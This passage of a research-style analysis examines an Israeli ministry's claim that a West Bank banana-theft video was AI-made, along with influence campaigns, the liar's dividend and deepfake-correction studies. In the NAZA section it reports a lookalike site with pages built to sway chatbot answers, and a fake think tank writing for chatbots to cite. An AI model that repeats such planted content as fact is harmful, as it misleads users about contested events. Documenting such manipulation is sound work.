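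The ministry probably paid for the campaign. Four insiders and a set of documents are better evidence than a general denial, even though the Times did not name the insiders. The three reports may not be fully independent, since all came out on the same day and could rest partly on the same documents. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, took the reports seriously enough to call for an Israeli investigation.

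By most accounts the campaign achieved little. Ynet reported that it did not gain followers, so it is better evidence of the ministry's willingness to deceive than of its skill at deceiving.

### Later reports about the ministry

Later findings have strengthened the case against STOIC more than the case against the ministry. In December 2024, DFRLab described more than 50 previously undetected accounts that seemed to have some connection to the exposed network. A month earlier, it had found another network posing as Americans and Canadians, but it did not know whether the two were linked.

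Haaretz later obtained internal documents from Voices for Israel, a non-profit that the ministry operates. According to The New Arab's *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support*, the documents call AI a "core tool". An earlier plan by the group, Project Max, proposed a "Technological War Room" with "distribution and disruption capabilities" for mass "perception operations". These phrases suggest an interest in covert methods, but the plan doesn't show that anyone used them.

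The New Arab quotes the Foreign Ministry as denying that it had paid influencers or used geofencing, a way of sending advertisements to phones in a chosen place. The denial doesn't cover what Voices for Israel planned to do with AI.

### The campaign against the film NAZA

A more recent campaign also used deceptive methods, but the published evidence doesn't connect it to the Diaspora ministry. It targeted *NAZA*, a documentary by the Israeli journalists Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor about how Israel's military planned its strikes in Gaza. The title is a military term for the number of civilians expected to die in a strike. The film premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026 and won a special jury prize two days later. The military denies the film's allegations and says outsiders can't verify anything about an anonymous man interviewed in it.

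Pouré (2026), in *Inside the Israel-backed ‘NAZA’ disinformation campaign*, described an investigation by the French news site Mediapart, which relied on a technical analysis by the research group AI Forensics. +972 Magazine, a left-wing Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published his article. He found that the campaign worked in several steps:

1. In mid-September, an unknown Israeli organisation registered the address Nazadocumentary.com. The site initially presented itself as the film's official site.
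2. Two days later, a 49-minute counter-documentary appeared there, with subtitles in 39 languages.
3. By 30 September, the site had stopped mentioning the original film and was promoting the counter-documentary.
4. The site also offered its pages in formats that AI systems can read easily. One page was designed to influence chatbots' answers to searches such as "Naza Film".

Pouré attributes the registration only to that unknown organisation. He names two of the counter-documentary's producers, the lawyer Ariel Averbuch and Roi Danino, a candidate for a right-wing party. He also writes that the investigation establishes "direct links with the Israeli state", but none of this identifies the Diaspora ministry.

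The clearest reported link to the state is who paid for the advertising. Angius (2026), in *Naza, il governo di Israele cerca di oscurare il film documentario*, reported that the Israeli Government Advertising Agency had paid for Google advertisements in Italy that invited people to watch *NAZA* online but led to the lookalike site. We can't tell from the agency's name which part of the government ordered them, because the agency buys advertising for other bodies. For example, it promoted videos on the Foreign Ministry's YouTube channel in a 2025 campaign, according to the German broadcaster DW.

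*Israel plans global pushback against Venice-winning Gaza film NAZA as diplomats warn* (Eichner, 2026) reported that the military, the Foreign Ministry and the National Public Diplomacy Directorate were preparing the official response. *Israel plans global response to award-winning Gaza War film 'NAZA'* (i24NEWS, 2026) said the plan included paid digital advertising. On 8 October, the Directorate gave the makers of the counter-documentary certificates of appreciation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PMO honors NAZA, The True Story filmmakers for challenging allegations*. The Directorate's head, Tzipi Hotovely, praised the film's tens of millions of views. Al Jazeera later estimated the true number at a few hundred thousand.

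Two other operations have reported links to Israel but not to the Diaspora ministry. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, an Israeli-backed "fake think tank" whose output was designed for chatbots to cite. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, judged that an Israeli government entity or a close contractor had most likely run an influence operation aimed at Iran. These cases are a reason to check official Israeli claims about online content, but not to blame the ministry for either operation without evidence that it took part.

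### How much should the record matter?

A reputation for deception matters most when readers have nothing else to go on. If the ministry had announced only that the banana video was fake, its record would be a good reason to withhold judgement. But it also described specific errors in the picture, such as a tool that changes shape, and an error like that is equally good evidence whoever points it out. Readers need to know whether the ministry described the clip accurately.

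In the earlier worked example, seeing a tool change shape raised the probability that the clip was AI-made from 20% to 88%. We can use the same invented rates to estimate the effect of doubts about the ministry.

Now suppose that readers have only the ministry's report that the tool changes, and that the ministry would wrongly report such a change in 5% of clips without one. The report then raises the probability to 69%. If the ministry would make that mistake in 20% of such clips, the probability is 44%. If an outsider checked the frames and saw the tool change, the probability would go back to 88%, regardless of how much anyone trusts the ministry.

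Such a mistake could be honest. Suppose a monitoring team screens 1,000 real videos that make Israel look bad, using software that wrongly flags 2.5% of real footage, the rate Liu and colleagues found for the detector Skyra-RL. The software would flag 25 of them. Staff hoping to find fakes might not look hard for innocent explanations, and the public would hear only about the videos they decided to expose.

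When a source has a side to defend, its claim to have debunked something can be very unreliable. Gazawood, an Israeli account on X, claims to expose Palestinian lies from Gaza. Métézeau (2025), in *Gazawood*, reported FakeReporter's finding that only 5.75% of the account's supposed exposures were credible. Métézeau doesn't name the ministry among the people behind the account, so this figure doesn't estimate the ministry's accuracy.

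There are also reasons to give the ministry's word some weight. It acknowledged that Palestinian media had reported a theft before the video appeared, although its story would have been simpler without this detail. It credited France 24 with exposing the olive tree video. It also took a risk by making a specific claim about a widely seen clip. If the video was real, whoever filmed it could embarrass the ministry by releasing the original, although a Palestinian who had filmed settlers might fear reprisals.

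### Which of the ministry's claims can outsiders check?

The ministry's claims differ greatly in how far they depend on trust:

| Claim | What an outsider would need | Depends on trust in the ministry? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools change shape between frames | A copy of the clip | No |
| Hands and faces are distorted | A copy of the clip, ideally the first upload | No |
| Palestinian media reported a theft and damage on 4 and 7 November | The reports | No |
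| Some posts have identical captions | Links to the posts | Partly |
| Software found signs of AI | The software's name, results and error rate | Yes |
| The clip had more than 1.5 million views by 17 November | A list of the posts counted, with their views that day | Yes |
| Some accounts are suspected bots | The accounts' names and the reasons for suspicion | Yes |
| The case is part of a "significant development" in disinformation | A definition and figures from earlier years | It is an interpretation |

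The claims about visual errors are the easiest to check and the most important for deciding whether the video is fake. The video could be fake even if everything the ministry said about bots is wrong.

The claims that depend on trust mostly concern how the clip spread. The ministry could publish a list of links, which would let outsiders compare the captions and look at the accounts without revealing any secret methods. The view count is harder to check because the counters keep rising, so outsiders would need screenshots or archived pages from 17 November.

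Cohen Scali's phrase "a significant development" is an interpretation with little evidence behind it. He would need to show that the combination he described, of unverified reports, AI videos and networks of accounts, had become more common or more effective, and the press accounts include no figures on either. The elements also weren't new, since AI-generated videos of supposed Israeli strikes circulated in July 2025, and the STOIC campaign had paired AI-written text with fake accounts and fake news sites by 2024.

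Chikli's description of such videos as a weapon in a battle "against Israel" is also an interpretation. It assumes a purpose, but the press accounts don't establish who made the banana video or why.

### Applying the same standard to WAFA

WAFA is also an official body with a stake in the dispute. Its website has sections for the Palestinian presidency, the cabinet and the Palestine Liberation Organization, and it publishes the Palestinian government's diplomatic messages. It ran *Foreign Ministry condemns escalating Israeli colonist attacks on Palestinian farmers* (2026) four weeks before the reported banana theft, and *Palestinian Foreign Ministry rejects Israeli narratives used to justify crimes against Palestinians* (2026) in July. A report of settlers robbing a farmer supports the case that the Palestinian government makes abroad, much as a report of a fake video supports Israel's.

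WAFA's claims about the theft also differ in how far they can be checked. A visitor could have checked the damaged fence, the missing fruit and the names of the two landowners. The claim that settlers were responsible depends on unnamed local sources, so readers have to trust WAFA's choice of sources, as they have to trust the ministry's choice of software. "Colonists" is an interpretation of what settlers are doing in the West Bank, and no inspection of the farm could confirm or refute it.

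The ministry's main claim is still easier to test than WAFA's because any surviving copy of the clip contains the same frames as it did in November, even if compression has blurred them. The farm's owners, however, may have repaired the fence and cleared away the cut stalks within weeks, leaving little for an outsider to examine by December.

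## Does exposing a fake make people doubt real footage?

It can, but the effect seems to depend on how people hear about the fake. In experiments, general warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) made people doubt real videos. There is less evidence on the effect of exposing one particular clip, as the ministry did. Searches found nobody who had cited the banana video to dismiss a specific piece of real evidence.

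### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in 2019. It refers to the benefit that people accused of real wrongdoing gain when the public knows that evidence can be faked. The process has three steps:

1. People learn that anyone can fake a convincing video.
2. Someone shown doing wrong in a real video calls it a fake.
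3. Some people believe the denial, and others decide that they can't tell and stop trying to judge.

Exposing a fake contributes to the first step, even if the exposure is accurate and well meant.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the third step as a calculation, in which the credibility of a denial equals the share of videos people think are fake. Suppose a viewer thinks that 5% of videos of settler attacks are fake. The people accused would probably deny a real video as readily as a fake one, so after their denial the chance that the video is fake is still 5%. If the viewer came to think that 30% were fake, the same denial would have a 30% chance of being true.

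One exposed fake should hardly change that estimate. Someone who assumed that 50 of 1,000 such videos were fake, and then learned that one more was, should raise their estimate from 5% to 5.1%. People may react much more strongly if they remember one striking case and forget the many ordinary videos, or if an official presents the case as part of a trend, as Cohen Scali did.

Signed provenance data could make the problem worse for some people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most real recordings are signed, nobody can plausibly deny the signed ones, but the unsigned ones become easier to deny. Suppose 1,000 real videos and 50 fakes are in circulation, so about 5% are fake. If 800 of the real videos are signed, 200 real videos and 50 fakes remain unsigned, and 20% of those are fake. It would then be easier to dismiss a real video from a farmer whose phone doesn't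 sign recordings.

A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on war crimes trials, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. It argues that such a claim can have procedural value even if the judges reject it. The other side may have to spend time and money proving the file is genuine, which a newspaper or a court can afford more easily than a farmer can.

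### Do politicians gain by calling real evidence fake?

The largest test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was misinformation or the video a deepfake. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

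Two of the experiments compared text with video, using the same design almost two years apart. The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, compared with no response. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The researchers describe 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as medium.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
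|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

The gains against text were large enough to matter politically. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal without a response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. Against video, only one of the four tests found a gain. That test took place just after the 2022 American elections, when party loyalty may have been unusually strong. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022. Schiff and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explained the result.

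Part of the liar's dividend may have little to do with fakes. In another of the five experiments, which used only text, politicians gained more support by claiming misinformation than by apologising. But the claim's advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain from the false claim.

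These results suggest that WAFA's text report of the banana theft is easier to deny than a real video of it would be. But the participants were Americans judging politicians' remarks, and people who already have strong views on the West Bank might respond differently.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), a newer study, did find that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can help a politician. In a German sample, 182 people watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech and were told that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the first politician 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the second 4.07 and 3.01.

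The false claim discredited the video less than those gaps suggest. An apology confirms the embarrassing behaviour, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In the researchers' own analysis, participants' doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students.

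Still, participants doubted the real clips more than the earlier American results would suggest. They rated each clip from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. The first politician's clip scored 5.21 after the false claim, and 4.09 even among those who had read an apology for the claim. Grohmann and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2024, before today's most realistic generators existed, so doubt may have grown since.

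### Do warnings make people doubt real videos?

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that a general warning made people more suspicious of real videos without helping them identify fakes. The warning, placed above a video, said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. It didn't say that the video itself was fake.

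In the first of two experiments, run in 2020, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording.

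The second experiment used real 2002 footage of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect women's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points, and the share who thought the video was a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%. The share who said that he had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points.

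Ternovski and colleagues caution against applying their results to every kind of information about deepfakes, because they tested only an alarming message shown immediately before the video. They also didn't measure how quickly the suspicion faded. The ministry's finding was about one clip, so it differs from the warning in the experiments. Chikli's description of AI videos as a "destructive weapon" is closer to that warning.

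People have seen far more AI video since 2020, but they don't seem to have started calling everything fake. In November 2025, *Sure Enough to Share?* asked 973 American adults to judge 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and showed little bias towards either "AI" or "human-made", which implies that they mistook somewhat more than a third of the real clips for AI. That is close to the 36% in the survey by Sarfraz and colleagues. But both studies asked people to look for fakes, so they don't show how often people doubt real videos while scrolling.

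*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eye movements and found no significant difference between real and AI-generated videos. But once people knew that a video could be fake, they watched it differently, searching for anomalies that would confirm what they expected. Users who doubted Netanyahu's real videos in March 2026 seem to have done the same.

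None of these experiments tested the situation after the banana video, in which an official body exposes one fake and people then see different, real footage of the same kind of event. A direct test would randomly assign people to read either the ministry's finding or an unrelated article, then show both groups a genuine video of settlers taking crops. If the first group believed the genuine video less, reading the finding would have caused the added doubt.

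### Netanyahu's "hoax" remark

On 30 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the banana video appeared, Netanyahu called the attention to settler violence a "tremendous hoax", according to Al-Monitor's *West Bank settlers attack Israeli activists as Netanyahu claims 'hoax'* (2026). n-tv's *Netanjahu* (2026) reports that when an American journalist pressed him about the escalating violence, he replied irritably that only a few hundred young offenders were involved.

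Netanyahu's other statements suggest that he was disputing the scale of settler violence, not its existence. In July, he told CNN that it was "blown out of proportion" and involved only about 150 youths, and he blamed lenient courts (ynet, *Netanyahu says settler violence is 'blown out of proportion,' blames courts*, 2026). The day before the "hoax" remark, he condemned overnight riots and called those responsible a "fringe group of rioters" who didn't represent a law-abiding settler community (Swan, *Netanyahu ‘strongly condemns’ West Bank settler violence after overnight riots*, 2026).

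Even if his numbers are right, they don't make the problem small, because a few hundred people could easily carry out the roughly 260 attacks the UN counted in October 2025.

Searches found no direct clarification of the word "hoax". The closest statement came on 17 October, when Netanyahu vowed to crack down on what he called the "affliction" of Jewish violence, according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu vows to eradicate Jewish violence in Judea and Samaria* (2026).

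Netanyahu's office was disputing particular reports of violence at about the same time. On 16 October, it cast doubt on whether Jewish extremists had brutally beaten Heidi Levine, a 63-year-old American photojournalist for The Washington Post. IsraelInfo's *Реакция канцелярии Нетанияху на избиение журналистки WPost* ("Netanyahu's office reacts to the beating of a WPost journalist") reports that the office also said nobody would be allowed to use disputed incidents to demonise hundreds of thousands of law-abiding settlers. It also reports that Levine, speaking from her hospital bed, called the office's account a complete lie and an insult.

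After reports the next day that masked Israelis had attacked European diplomats, the office urged "caution before drawing conclusions". The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu addresses accusations by European diplomats about attack in West Bank* also ran under another headline, in which Netanyahu warned of a "campaign to smear Israel".

These statements resemble the claim that blamed opponents in the American experiments, the only one that worked against video. They are not strictly examples of the liar's dividend, because the coverage doesn't report Netanyahu or his office calling any footage AI-generated. A supporter who already believes in a smear campaign can explain the next video of settlers as part of it, and an exposed fake makes that explanation more convincing.

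### The olive video from al-Mughayyir

The day after the "hoax" remark, a video showed several settlers in al-Mughayyir, a Palestinian village in the central West Bank, damaging olive trees and taking the fruit while Israeli soldiers stood by. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026) attributes this account to The Times of Israel in *视频曝光！以媒* ("Video exposed! Israeli media"). The events closely resemble those in the banana video.

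The al-Mughayyir video is probably authentic, but its published verification is thin because Huanqiu doesn't say who filmed it or how The Times of Israel verified it. Unlike the banana theft, however, an Israeli newspaper covered this incident. The soldiers also make the video easier to check, because the army should know whether it had troops in the village that day.

Evidence of attacks during the olive harvest doesn't depend on this video either. On the same day, settlers attacked Jewish and Arab activists who were accompanying Palestinian farmers south of Bethlehem, according to Al-Monitor. Standing Together, the activists' movement, said the attackers used clubs, pepper spray and stones. Its account comes from people who were there, some of them Israeli, so showing that the banana grove video was fake would not refute it.

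### Has anyone used the banana video to dismiss other evidence?

The closest example found is the Free Republic post that labelled the story "Pallywood". Words Matter also tagged it "gazawood", the name of the debunking account that FakeReporter found unreliable. The tags place the banana video in a supposed pattern of Palestinian fakery, but the post doesn't name any other video or incident for readers to doubt.

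Among officials, Cohen Scali came closest by grouping unverified reports with AI videos, but he didn't say that the theft was invented.

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that the exposure did no harm, because searches can't cover private WhatsApp groups or detect people who stop believing videos of settlers without saying so.

### The harm of leaving a fake uncorrected

Staying silent about fakes to protect trust in real footage would have drawbacks too. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which deepfakes convinced more than 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals were real. Fake text and audio were about as convincing. The deepfakes also made people think worse of the politicians they depicted.

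A fake video of settlers can damage the reputation of the whole group, including people who have never stolen anything. Some viewers may also blame Israelis or Jews in general.

The owners of the banana grove also have an interest in correcting a fake. If journalists and campaigners rely on it as footage of the owners' loss, its later exposure can make the loss itself look invented. If the clip is fake, the owners could have protected their complaint by saying early on that it didn't show their land. A correction from them would also have been hard to dismiss as Israeli propaganda.

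### How to word a correction

Corrections should be about the specific video, because a general warning either does little or makes people doubt real videos too. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, examined whether deepfakes still influence people who have been told about them. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, a blog post that appears to describe the same research, says that a warning about the particular video was better than a general one at convincing people that it was fake. General warnings didn't reliably make people more sceptical, though they did in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues.

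Even a good correction may not undo all the damage. According to Red Sky Alliance, many participants in one study accepted that a video was fake but still judged the person in it guilty. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another study, in which fact-checks lowered belief in fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although the negative feelings largely faded within a week. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

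Training may work better than warnings. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games helped people spot political deepfakes. But Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation also increase scepticism. A fair test of any correction or lesson therefore has to include real videos. If belief in fakes and belief in real videos both fall by 20 percentage points, people have only become more suspicious.

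A correction of the banana video needs to make clear that a fake clip does not mean there was no theft. Baruch's English headline follows the question "Hilltop activists vandalizing a banana grove?" with the statement that an AI fake has drawn millions of views. Someone who reads only the headline could reasonably conclude that no vandalism took place.

A better correction would identify the error in the picture and then state what remains unknown. It could say, "This clip appears to be AI-generated, because a tool visibly changes shape. It is not evidence about the banana theft that WAFA reported on 4 November, which nobody has independently confirmed or disproved." The first sentence would be justified only if someone had checked the frames and seen the change. The research supports being specific about the clip, but the experiments described above didn't test whether the second sentence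 would keep people believing a true report.
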